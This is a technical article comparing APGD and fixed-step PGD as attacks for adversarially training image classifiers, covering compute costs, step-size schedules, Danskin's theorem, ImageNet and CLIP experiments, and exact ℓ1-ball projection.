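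The formula slightly undercounts for APGD. PGD can return its last point without computing the loss there, but APGD has to know whether that point is the best so far. Torchattacks also computes a gradient at the last point, which it never uses, and begins with an extra forward pass to check which images the network gets right. The counts below include the weight update:

| Training attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | N = 2 | N = 10 |
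|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | N + 1 | N + 1 | 3 and 3 | 11 and 11 |
| APGD, published pseudocode | N + 2 | N + 1 | 4 and 3 | 12 and 11 |
| APGD, Torchattacks with `best_loss=True` | N + 3 | N + 2 | 5 and 4 | 13 and 12 |

With ten steps, the library version needs only slightly more backward passes than PGD, but with two steps it needs a third more. All these counts overstate the computation relative to ordinary training, because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels and can skip those for the weights.

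APGD uses only modestly more memory than PGD. PGD stores the original images, the current point and its gradient. APGD also stores the previous iterate, for the momentum term, and the best point. Torchattacks adds the latest misclassified point and the gradient at the best point, for a total of four extra batch-sized arrays. For 128 CIFAR-10 images in 32-bit numbers, each array takes 1.6 MB. Singh and colleagues trained their small ImageNet networks in batches of 1,392 on eight GPUs with 40 GB of memory each. If the batch is split evenly, each GPU handles 174 images of 224 × 224 pixels. Each array would then take about 105 MB, and all four would take about 1% of the GPU's memory.

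For each image, APGD also stores the step size, the best loss so far, the best loss at the previous checkpoint, whether it halved the step there, and the loss after each step. These values take up almost no memory, but Torchattacks copies each image's loss from the GPU to the CPU at every step, which may make the GPU wait.

### Two steps: a fixed-step attack in practice

With N = 2, the published pseudocode always takes two steps of size 2ε. Under ℓ∞, the first step moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its allowed range, so a random start affects these values only through the signs of the gradient.

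To follow the second step, measure each pixel's displacement from its original value and leave aside the limits on pixel values. From a clean start, a pixel with a positive gradient moves to +ε. If its gradient stays positive, it remains there. If its gradient flips, the PGD part of the update leads to −ε, and the momentum update gives

ε + 0.75 · (−ε − ε) + 0.25 · (ε − 0) = −0.25ε

With ε = 4/255, a pixel at level 100 goes to 104 and then to 99. If the pixel starts from a random displacement r instead of 0, its displacement after the second step is −(ε + r)/4, which lies between −0.5ε and 0. So the second step can never carry a pixel from one edge to the other.

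With a budget of two iterations, the checkpoint formula gives iterations 1 and 2, but the loop in the pseudocode ends after iteration 1. At that checkpoint, APGD may halve the step size and go back to the best point found so far. Neither change can affect the result, because no steps remain and APGD returns the best point anyway.

Two-step APGD from a clean start is in fact almost the same as plain PGD with a constant step of 1.25ε and no momentum:

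| Two-step attack from a clean start | Final displacement if the gradient stays positive | Final displacement if it flips |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | ε | −0.25ε |
| PGD, step ε | ε | 0 |
| PGD, step 1.25ε | ε | −0.25ε |
| PGD, step 2ε | ε | −ε |

The two attacks also have the same first iterate, so they compute the same second gradient. They differ for pixels whose first gradient is zero or whose range is limited by the image box. APGD also returns the best of its three points, whereas PGD returns the last one. This choice is the only part of two-step APGD that responds to the progress of the search, because the step size never adapts. If a network trained with two-step APGD is more robust than one trained with two-step PGD, the reason must therefore be the longer steps, the momentum or the choice of the best point.

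With N = 1, APGD also has no momentum. One-step APGD from a clean start is FGSM, except that it returns the original image if the step does not raise the loss.

In Torchattacks, the first test comes before the second step and compares the first loss with zero. With cross-entropy, the first step therefore always counts as a rise, so the test never shortens the second step. DLR is never positive for a correctly classified image, so with DLR the test halves the step to ε for every image that the network still gets right, even if the first step raised its loss.

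Under cross-entropy, APGD needs at least three steps for step-size halving to have any effect. In the pseudocode, the third step has length ε if the first step failed to raise the loss. In Torchattacks, it has length ε if the second step failed to raise the loss. Halving is therefore more likely in Torchattacks, because a full-length first step will usually raise the loss, while the second can easily overshoot.

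### Ten steps: coarse adaptation

With N = 10, the pseudocode applies its test at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Calling the move from one iterate to the next a step, the table shows which steps each checkpoint covers and how short the later steps can become:

| Checkpoint | Steps it covers | Rises needed | Next step size if APGD halves it every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 of 3 | ε, for steps 5 and 6 |
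| 5 | 4 and 5 | 2 of 2 | ε/2, for step 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 of 1 | ε/4, for step 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 of 1 | ε/8, for step 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 of 1 | ε/16, for step 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 of 1 | No steps left |

In ten-step APGD, the first four steps always have length 2ε, so the attack explores for at least 40% of its iterations. Over the remaining six, the step size can shrink to ε/16, which is half a pixel intensity level when ε = 8/255. The ten-step version can therefore still move from a broad search to a local one, as the full attack does.

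When APGD runs for only a few steps during training, it decides whether to halve its step size on much less evidence. Croce and Hein require at least 75% of the steps in a period to raise the loss. In a period of three steps or fewer, a single failure takes the share below 75%, so effectively every step must raise the loss.

Returning to the best point also interferes with the test. If APGD halves the step at checkpoint 5, it replaces iterate 6 with the best point so far. Checkpoint 6 then compares the loss at iterate 6 with the loss at iterate 5. Unless iterate 5 was itself the best point, this counts as a rise, although no gradient step produced it. In a run of 100 iterations, such a return accounts for at most one sixth of the comparisons at the next checkpoint, and usually less, but here it accounts for the only one.

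Torchattacks applies its tests for halving the step size after step 2 and after every later step. The first test depends only on step 2, because step 1 always counts as a rise under cross-entropy. The code can halve the step size eight times before the last step, down to ε/128, while the pseudocode stops at ε/16. Two researchers who both report ten-step APGD training may therefore be using noticeably different attacks.

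### Semantic segmentation

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) uses APGD for evaluation, in three runs of 300 iterations with different losses. For training it uses PGD on cross-entropy, with two or five steps and ε = 4/255. In the paper's experiments, training with the evaluation losses gave no improvement over cross-entropy.

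The experiments compared two starting points for the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image: an ordinary ImageNet classifier and an adversarially trained one. The next table gives pixel accuracy under attack for one architecture on PASCAL-VOC, a standard segmentation dataset. The pass counts are calculated from the compute formula and exclude backbone training.

| Backbone | Steps | Epochs | Passes per image | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
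|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 88.6% | 71.7% |

Training with a two-step attack for 50 epochs gave almost no robustness when it started from an ordinary backbone, but it worked well from a robust one. With the ordinary backbone, adding attack steps helped more than adding epochs. Five steps for 50 epochs took a third as much compute as two steps for 300 epochs and left the network 21 points more accurate at 8/255. APGD can help such training indirectly if it is used to train the backbone. Singh and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifiers with APGD, and they cite segmentation as a task where robust ImageNet models could help.

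### Vision-language encoders

Researchers who fine-tune vision-language models have also mostly trained with PGD and kept APGD for testing. Much of this work concerns CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors and places an image close to a text that describes it. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two language models that accept images, use CLIP's image encoder with frozen weights, so a robust encoder can replace the original without retraining the language model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tune the encoder for this purpose with a method called FARE. Writing φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for the original, the attack solves

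maximise ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂² subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Training then lowers this distance, so that an attacked image keeps nearly the same vector as the clean one. The method needs no labels. The attack must start from a random point, at least at first, because φ equals φ₀ before any fine-tuning. The distance and its gradient are then both zero at z = x, so neither PGD nor APGD could move if it started from the clean image.

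Their public code, RobustVLM, trains FARE with ten PGD steps of 1/255 and a radius of 2/255 or 4/255, for two epochs on ImageNet. It uses the same attack settings for TeCoA, an older method that relies on class labels. The fixed step is half the smaller radius but a quarter of the larger one. APGD would adjust its step to the radius, which Singh and colleagues give as a reason for training with it. RobustVLM uses APGD to attack finished models. One example runs it for 10,000 iterations on a single image, which takes about two hours on an A100 GPU.

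Later projects have reused the recipe. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tunes three CLIP encoders with FARE and TeCoA for two epochs at a radius of 4/255, to measure how similar two images look. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) applies FARE to a detector of AI-generated images, training with PGD at 4/255 and testing with 100 iterations of APGD at 4/255 and 8/255.

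PGD also remains common in 2026. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) calls it the usual way to approximate the inner maximisation, and focuses on replacing fixed text prompts such as "A photo of a dog" with richer descriptions of each class. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains CLIP with two PGD steps, with both the radius and the step size set to 1/255. If this attack starts from the clean image, a pixel whose gradient changes sign between the two steps returns to its original value. Two-step APGD would move that pixel a quarter of an intensity level past its original value and treat nearly every other pixel as PGD does, so switching to APGD would barely change the training images.

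## Whether APGD trains more robust models than fixed-step PGD

Training with APGD should produce a more robust network than training with fixed-step PGD if APGD finds perturbations with a higher loss, if weight updates on those perturbations reduce the worst-case loss more, and if a lower worst-case loss makes the network more robust. Any of these conditions can fail, so a stronger attack may not train a more robust network. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained the same ImageNet network once with each attack. APGD raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, but it lowered clean accuracy and robustness in two other norms.

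### Whether APGD finds a higher loss during training

Croce and Hein found that APGD reached a higher average loss than PGD for every number of iterations they tried. However, the smallest number they tried was 25, and all four of their networks were fully trained. Attacks used in adversarial training usually run for two to ten steps on a network that is still being trained.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) disputes the comparison even for networks that are already trained. PGD with a fixed ℓ∞ step can fall into a cycle, as in the one-dimensional example that alternated between 1 and −1. Each plain PGD step depends only on the current point, so once the attack returns exactly to an earlier point, it repeats the same points until it runs out of iterations. The paper's method detects such cycles and either stops attacking the image or continues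 from a random point.

With this change, PGD often reduced robust accuracy more than APGD did, and with much less computation. The paper also reports that PGD alone, without any tuning, is often the stronger attack on newer architectures, and it describes the original comparison as not completely fair. These results weaken the general claim that an adaptive step beats a fixed one. They matter less for training, because a ten-step attack has few steps in which to get stuck in a cycle.

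Training recipes also tend to use a fixed step that already works well. For example, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) trains on CIFAR-10-sized perturbations with ten PGD steps of 2/255 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and with steps of 32/255 at an ℓ2 radius of 128/255. Both steps are ε/4, the size that most often worked best for PGD in Croce and Hein's tests. APGD's median advantage over PGD with that step and momentum was only a quarter of a point on cross-entropy. APGD's advantage in training is therefore likely to be small unless the PGD step is badly chosen.

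### What Danskin's theorem requires

The link between a high-loss perturbation and a useful weight update rests on Danskin's theorem. For one image, let φ be the highest loss in the permitted set S, as a function of the weights θ:

φ(θ) = max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, δ)

Let S* be the set of perturbations that reach this maximum. If S is closed and bounded and the gradient of L with respect to the weights is continuous in both θ and δ, then moving the weights in a direction h changes φ at the rate

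φ′(θ; h) = max over δ ∈ S* of h · ∇_θ L(θ, δ)

If there is only one maximiser δ*, the gradient of φ is simply ∇_θ L(θ, δ*), the gradient that adversarial training uses.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and max-pooling layers make the loss non-smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. As evidence that the method works anyway, they report that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. But their curves plot the loss PGD found, which is only a lower bound on φ.

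The non-smoothness is a smaller problem than the lack of an exact maximiser. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for functions that are not smooth in θ, but it still needs at least one exact maximiser. A suboptimal perturbation can give a useless direction, or a zero gradient that leaves the weights unchanged.

The theorem also does not rank suboptimal perturbations, so a higher loss need not mean a better update. Suppose an image has three permitted perturbations, A, B and C, and the network has a single weight θ, currently 0:

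| Perturbation found | Loss as a function of θ | Loss at θ = 0 | θ after a step of 0.02 that lowers this loss | Worst-case loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + θ | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.9 − θ | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| C | 0.5 + θ | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.98 |

An attack that finds B is much stronger than one that finds C, yet training on B raises the worst-case loss and training on C lowers it. A stronger attack reliably improves training only if it finds A or a perturbation whose gradient resembles A's.

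Under stricter assumptions, a higher loss does guarantee a more accurate gradient. Suppose the attack is climbing the highest peak and the loss is strongly concave there, meaning that it curves downwards at least as fast as a parabola with curvature μ. A perturbation whose loss falls short of the peak by g then lies within √(2g/μ) of the maximiser. If the weight gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance between perturbations, its error is at most

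β · √(2g/μ)

Cutting the attack's shortfall to a quarter halves this bound, so APGD's late, short steps could improve the update if the attack is on the highest peak. The bound does not apply on other peaks, and neither APGD nor PGD provides a way to check whether the peak it found is the highest.

### When several perturbations are equally bad

Even a perturbation that exactly maximises the loss may give a harmful update. Mądry and colleagues had drawn a corollary from Danskin's theorem, which implied that a gradient step on any such perturbation would lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

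A simpler example shows the same failure. Give the network two weights, a and b, both currently 0, and let two perturbations have the losses

L₁ = 1 + a + b  and  L₂ = 1 − 2a + b

Both losses equal 1, so both perturbations are maximisers. The gradient of L₁ is (1, 1), and a step of size η against it sets both weights to −η. L₁ falls to 1 − 2η, but L₂ rises to 1 + η, so the worst-case loss rises for every η > 0. Danskin's formula gives the correct rate of change here, +1, because it takes the maximum over both perturbations, whereas the step used the gradient for only one. Lowering b alone would have reduced both losses.

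Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties cause the same problem. If L₁ starts 0.01 above L₂, the step on L₁ lowers the worst-case loss only if η is below 0.01. Near-ties may be common, since in Mądry and colleagues' experiment PGD found many peaks that were far apart but had almost the same loss. The weight gradients at those peaks may not conflict as they do in this example, however, and the experiment did not compare them.

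*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to using a single adversarial example. An update that makes a network less sensitive to one perturbation of an image may make it more sensitive to another. APGD also returns one perturbation per image, so the same concern applies to it. Someone worried about conflicting gradients might gain more from training on a second perturbation than from slightly raising the loss at the first.

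Latorre and colleagues propose an alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction, which approximates the steepest descent direction from a finite set of adversarial examples. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it raised robustness faster than PGD early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. PGD training still did better with ReLU and batch normalisation, a very common combination, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Their counterexample removes a mathematical guarantee from adversarial training, but it does not show that standard adversarial training usually goes wrong.

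### Whether a stronger attack trains a more robust network

Several experiments have varied the attack used in training and measured the robustness of the resulting models. None used APGD, but they test the assumption that training against a stronger attack produces a more robust model.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how close an attack has come to a local maximum. Their measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), is the most that the loss could still rise within the ball if the current gradient held everywhere. With w for the gradient at the current point and d for the displacement from the original image, it equals

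FOSC = ε‖w‖₁ − Σ wᵢdᵢ = Σ |wᵢ| · (ε − dᵢ · sign(wᵢ))

A pixel with a gradient of 0.01 per intensity level and a limit of 8 levels adds nothing to the FOSC if its perturbation is already +8, 0.06 if it is +2, and 0.16 if it is −8. A total of zero means that every pixel with a non-zero gradient has reached its limit in the direction of the gradient, or that the gradient is zero everywhere. A low FOSC does not mean that the attack has found the highest loss within the limits.

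Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20 PGD steps and varied the step size from ε down to ε/8. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust networks, and ε/8 produced the least robust. The more robust networks were trained on perturbations with FOSC values closer to zero, but the loss distributions were almost the same for every step size. With a step size of ε/6, changing the number of steps from 10 to 40 made little difference to robustness.

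These results support careful maximisation, but they also suggest that the loss an attack reaches is a poor guide to how useful the attack is in training. However, each network's losses were measured with its own training attack, so two networks could have equal losses, one under a weak attack and the other under a strong one, but different worst-case losses. The experiment also shows that the step size matters. A comparison with PGD would favour APGD more if PGD used a step size of ε/8 rather than ε/4.

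The timing of strong attacks matters too. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM, a much weaker attack, for the first 20 of 120 epochs. This made the final network more robust, and PGD converged better late in training. They conclude that strong attacks are unnecessary early in training and may even be harmful. Their training method therefore stops PGD on each image once it meets the FOSC threshold, which starts loose and falls steadily to zero. This method significantly improved robustness over standard PGD training.

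*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) stops PGD on an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, to keep adversarial images from moving deep into another class's region, where images from different classes mix and become hard to separate. The attack still grows stronger during training, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. APGD does nearly the opposite, since it uses its whole iteration budget and returns the point with the highest loss. If the argument for early stopping is right, the extra loss APGD finds beyond the decision boundary is sometimes unhelpful for training.

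A network may also be too small to train against a strong attack. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks trained with PGD learned to predict only a single class, although the same networks could learn an accurate classifier from clean images. Larger networks did better, so the researchers recommended both high capacity and the strongest possible adversary.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the attacker and defender should not share the same loss. Cross-entropy suits the defender because it is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on classification error. But the image that maximises cross-entropy may still be classified correctly, so training on such images does not guarantee a lower worst-case error. They therefore keep cross-entropy for the defender and use the margin-based BETA as the attack.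 BETA runs once for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin.

BETA, which runs nine margin searches per image, matched AutoAttack on leading robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Although it is a much stronger attack than the one used in standard adversarial training, networks trained with it were only about as robust. Training with BETA did avoid robust overfitting, a decline in test robustness late in training.

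### The direct comparison on ImageNet

Singh and colleagues ran their comparison on ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters. They started from an ordinary ImageNet classifier, applied heavy data augmentation and trained for 50 epochs with two attack steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. They then used AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy on 5,000 validation images, with radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1.

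| Training attack | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, two steps | 72.8% | 45.4% | 39.1% | 16.5% |
| APGD, two steps | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| Difference in points | −1.8 | +1.1 | −1.0 | −1.6 |

Singh and colleagues prefer APGD because ℓ∞ robustness was their main goal. PGD did better in three of the four columns, so someone who cares equally about all four might prefer it.

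The ℓ∞ difference of 1.1 points amounts to 55 images. How likely it is to be due to the choice of test images depends on how many images only one of the two networks classified correctly under attack, which Singh and colleagues do not report. If it was 10% of the images, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.45 points and be 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is fairly convincing. If it was 20%, the standard error would be about 0.63 points and the difference 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is only suggestive.

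That calculation ignores variation between training runs. Two networks trained with the same attack usually end with slightly different accuracies because their random initialisation, image order and augmentation differ. With only one network per attack, nobody can tell how much of the 1.1 points comes from this variation. The same is true of the losses in the other columns.

The paper also does not give PGD's step size, which could determine the result when the attack takes only two steps. From a clean start, two steps of ε/4 move a pixel by at most ε/2, or two intensity levels at this radius, so the attack needs steps of at least ε/2 to reach the edge of the ball. PGD with a step of 1.25ε, here 5/255, would be almost identical to two-step APGD, except that APGD chooses the best point. If Singh and colleagues used a short step, much of the gain may come from APGD's longer steps, and a trainer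 could have obtained that part by increasing PGD's step size.

The results in the table fit this explanation. The PGD network had higher clean accuracy and lower ℓ∞ robustness than the APGD network, as would be expected from training on weaker perturbations. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the APGD network still classified 65% correctly under ℓ∞ attack, and the PGD network 62%. APGD may therefore have moved the network along the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness without improving that trade-off. Training with PGD using a longer step or a slightly larger radius would test this.

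The experiment does not test the adaptive step size, the feature that most distinguishes APGD from PGD, because the step size never changes in a two-step attack. A comparison using ten-step attacks, several training runs per attack, and a well-chosen step size for PGD would be more informative.

### The gain beside other changes to training

Singh and colleagues also varied many other parts of their training recipe, so the size of APGD's gain can be compared with the effects of those changes. In the table, ConvStem means two small convolutional layers replace the network's usual first layer. Passes per image follow the earlier formula and exclude ordinary pre-training.

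| Change | Network and training | ℓ∞ robust accuracy | Gain | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD to APGD | ConvNeXt-T, 50 epochs, 2 steps | 45.4% to 46.5% | 1.1 | 150 |
| One step to two | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem, 50 epochs | 46.4% to 47.5% | 1.1 | 100 to 150 |
| Two steps to three | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem, 300 epochs | 49.5% to 50.2% | 0.7 | 900 to 1,200 |
| 50 epochs to 300 | ConvNeXt-T, 2 steps | 46.5% to 48.6% | 2.1 | 150 to 900 |
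| Random start to ordinary pre-training | ConvNeXt-T, 50 epochs, 2 steps | 37.1% to 41.6% | 4.5 | 150 |
| Basic to heavy augmentation | ConvNeXt-T, pre-trained, 50 epochs, 2 steps | 41.6% to 46.5% | 4.9 | 150 |
| Usual first layer to ConvStem | ConvNeXt-T, 50 epochs, 2 steps | 46.5% to 47.5% | 1.0 | 150 |

Pre-training and heavy augmentation each improved robustness more than four times as much as APGD did. But heavy augmentation is less reliable than its row in the table suggests. It changed the ℓ∞ robustness of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, by only 0.1 points and lowered another ConvNeXt design's by 0.4. Ordinary pre-training raised robustness by 4.5 to 9.9 points in all six networks on which Singh and colleagues tried it.

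Changing the first layer had its largest effect on robustness in norms not used for training. On ConvNeXt-T with heavy augmentation, ConvStem raised both ℓ2 and ℓ1 robust accuracy by 9.7 points. This gain is several times larger than the drop in those norms when the same network was trained with APGD instead of PGD, so using ConvStem and APGD together could still give a large net gain.

APGD's gain took almost no extra computation. If the 1.1-point gain is real, switching to APGD helped as much as adding a second attack step, which took 50% more passes. Extra steps seem to help less as networks get larger and training gets longer. For ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, a network three times as large, a third step added only 0.14 points after 250 epochs.

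Even some changes that require no training have effects of similar size. Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels per side raised the robust accuracy of the 300-epoch ConvNeXt-T by 0.8 points. A bad setting can lower robust accuracy by far more than APGD raises it. Increasing the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem from 47.5% to 27.5%. Label smoothing made almost no difference in the same series of tests.

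APGD also accounts for about half of Singh and colleagues' lead over an earlier network. Debenedetti and colleagues had adversarially trained a ConvNeXt-T that reached 44.4% after 110 epochs with a one-step attack. Singh and colleagues' version beat it by 2.1 points when trained with APGD and still beat it by 1.0 when trained with PGD.

Earlier research on small images looked for gains in these settings. Singh and colleagues cite Gowal and colleagues' 2020 study and *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* from 2021 for detailed analyses of batch size, weight decay and learning-rate schedules, and for improvements from stronger training attacks, label smoothing and weight averaging. Those results come mainly from CIFAR-10 and older residual networks, and they do not always carry over to ImageNet, where label smoothing had a negligible effect.

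### Training and testing with the same attack

AutoAttack contains two versions of APGD, so Singh and colleagues tested the APGD-trained network partly with the attack used to train it. A network can learn to resist its training attack without becoming robust, as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks did. If this happened to a lesser degree with APGD training, testing with APGD would overstate the benefit.

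A large distortion is unlikely because the APGD runs in the test are far longer than the two-step training attack, and AutoAttack's other two attacks work differently from APGD. The APGD-trained network also did worse than the PGD-trained one in the ℓ2 and ℓ1 tests, which also included APGD, so it had no general resistance to the way APGD chooses steps.

A small bias could still matter because the whole difference is only 1.1 points. Singh and colleagues used one-step APGD to choose which saved version of each network to keep. This could add to the bias, but one-step APGD is so close to FGSM that it probably favours neither network much. Publishing separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks would help to check for bias. If the APGD-trained network kept its lead under Square Attack and under a long PGD attack on the margin loss, resistance to APGD in particular could not explain the gain.

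### Other adaptive attacks and current practice

APGD is one of several ways to adapt the inner attack. WITCHcraft uses random step sizes, ATAS sets a step size for each training example, and A2 uses a learned attacker. Like ATAS, APGD can use different step sizes for different images, but its step size depends only on the current attack run. The FOSC schedule and early-stopped PGD instead adapt the length of the attack and can save computation by stopping it early.

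APGD is designed to reach the highest loss it can in a fixed number of steps, whereas the FOSC schedule and early stopping allow a lower loss when a weaker perturbation might train the network better. Training could combine the two approaches by starting with a weak attack and switching to APGD in later epochs, which would be consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that convergence matters most towards the end of training.

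Fixed-step attacks remain the usual choice for adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) names FGSM and PGD as the attacks generally used to produce training perturbations. Some studies use APGD instead, such as *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, which trains with ten-step APGD, but this shows only that APGD works as a training attack. Showing that it works better than PGD requires training otherwise identical networks with each attack.

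## The ℓ1 ball and training against several norms

In the ImageNet comparison, replacing PGD with APGD changed ℓ∞ robust accuracy by about one point, but under ℓ1 the choice of attack can determine whether adversarial training produces a robust network. The algorithm described so far handles only ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so Croce and Hein designed a separate version, ℓ1-APGD, in *Mind the Box*.

ℓ1 needs its own version because its ball reaches far outside the image box. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 12, the ball contains points where a single colour value has changed by 12, although no value can change by more than 1. Under ℓ∞, the box cuts off only thin slices of the ball, at pixels that are already close to 0 or 1. Under ℓ1, it cuts off so much that the permitted set has quite a different shape, which affects both the projection and the best direction for a step.

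### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

Projecting onto an ℓ1 ball alone is straightforward. It shrinks every pixel's displacement from the original image by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, with λ chosen so that the remaining displacements add up to ε. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, and Maini and colleagues used this projection in their ℓ1 versions of PGD and then clipped the result to [0,1]. The clipped point is always permitted, but it can be much closer to the original image than it needs to be.

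An example with two pixels shows why. Let x = (0.9, 0.5) and ε = 0.5, and suppose that a step leads to u = (1.5, 0.7). The displacements of 0.6 and 0.2 sum to 0.8, which exceeds the radius by 0.3, so the projection takes 0.15 from each and gives (1.35, 0.55). Clipping then lowers the first pixel to 1, which leaves the attack at (1, 0.55), only 0.15 from x. Because the box already limits the first pixel's change to 0.1, the second pixel's change did not need to shrink. The exact projection keeps it and gives (1, 0.7), at distance 0.3.

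If the step leads to (1.5, 1) instead, clipping leaves displacements of 0.1 and 0.5, whose sum exceeds the radius. The exact projection then lowers the second pixel by 0.1 and gives (1, 0.9), on the surface of the ball. Projecting and then clipping gives (1, 0.7), a total displacement of only 0.3. Clipping and then projecting gives (0.95, 0.95), which is also on the surface but farther from (1.5, 1) than the exact projection is.

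For the general formula, let γᵢ be the room that pixel i has in the direction of its displacement, which is 1 − xᵢ upwards and xᵢ downwards:

P(u)ᵢ = xᵢ + sign(uᵢ − xᵢ) · max( 0, min( |uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ ) )

If the displacements add up to at most ε when λ = 0, no shrinking is needed. Otherwise λ is the value at which they add up to exactly ε. The sum is piecewise linear and falls as λ grows, with at most two bends per pixel, so λ can be found by sorting the bends and going through them until the sum reaches ε. Sorting takes time proportional to d log d, the same order as for the ordinary ℓ1 projection. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose unrelated method shares the abbreviation APGD, had derived the form of this solution in 2019 but gave no algorithm for computing it.

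Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection is never closer to x, in ℓ1 distance, than the approximate one. In their simulation with random images, when a step changed fewer than 50 values, the approximate projection was deep inside the ball, while the exact one stayed on the surface. SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh's attack, changes 1% of the values at each step, about 31 on CIFAR-10, so it could not easily reach large parts of the permitted set. On two test networks, the exact projection improved almost every attack, although the gain for SLIDE was slight.

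*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) used the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to avoid the projection, which it called complicated. Frank–Wolfe finds the permitted point that maximises a linear approximation of the loss and moves part of the way towards it, so it never leaves the permitted set. Tramèr and Boneh reported that SLIDE outperformed a Frank–Wolfe attack.

### How many pixels each step should change

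The box keeps every pixel in [0, 1], so the pixel with the largest gradient in absolute value can no longer use the whole ℓ1 allowance. Once it reaches 0 or 1, the rest goes to the pixel with the next largest gradient, and so on. For x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6), a gradient of (3, −2, 1, 0.5) and an allowance of 1, the first pixel rises by 0.1 to 1 and the second falls by 0.5 to 0. The third could rise by 0.8 but gets only the remaining 0.4, and the fourth does not change.

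For an image with uniformly random values and ε = 12, such a step changes 24.7 values on average. This is slightly more than 2ε, because each value can move by half its range on average. Croce and Hein see this as partly justifying SLIDE, which had changed many values per step for the sole purpose of making faster progress. But the right number of values to change depends on the image and the gradient, and changing 25 of 3,072 values per step would still be slow over 100 iterations.

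ℓ1-APGD therefore starts with dense steps and makes them sparser. Each step moves the values with the largest gradients by equal amounts, in the directions of their gradient signs, and the amounts add up to η. At first the step covers a fifth of all values and η = ε. On CIFAR-10, it moves 614 values by about five intensity levels each. After every m = ⌈0.04N⌉ iterations, the algorithm resets the share k of values that a step changes:

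k = ‖x_max − x‖₀ / (1.5d)

Here ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries, so the next steps change two thirds as many values as the best perturbation found so far. The step size follows from the change in k:

η ← max( η/1.5, ε/10 ) if k is at least 95% of its previous value

η ← ε otherwise

If the best perturbation is no longer getting much sparser, Croce and Hein take this as a sign that its sparsity is near the best level and that the step is too long to make progress. If it is still getting sparser, the new steps can reach parts of the permitted set that denser steps could not, so the algorithm restarts from the best point with full-length steps. In their experiments, the number of values per step ended up averaging around 2ε, although the rules don't enforce this.

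ℓ1-APGD adjusts its step size based on the number of changed pixels and can return to its longest step at any adjustment, whereas the version for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 uses the loss and can only shorten its step. In ℓ1-APGD, the loss affects the step size only indirectly, by determining which point is the best. The published ℓ1 algorithm also has no momentum.

ℓ1-APGD adjusts its parameters every 0.04N steps, rounded up. With N = 100, that is every four steps. With N up to 25, it is every step, which includes the ten-step runs usual in training. Six reductions in a row lower the step size to its minimum of ε/10, so even a ten-step run can move from a broad search to a local one.

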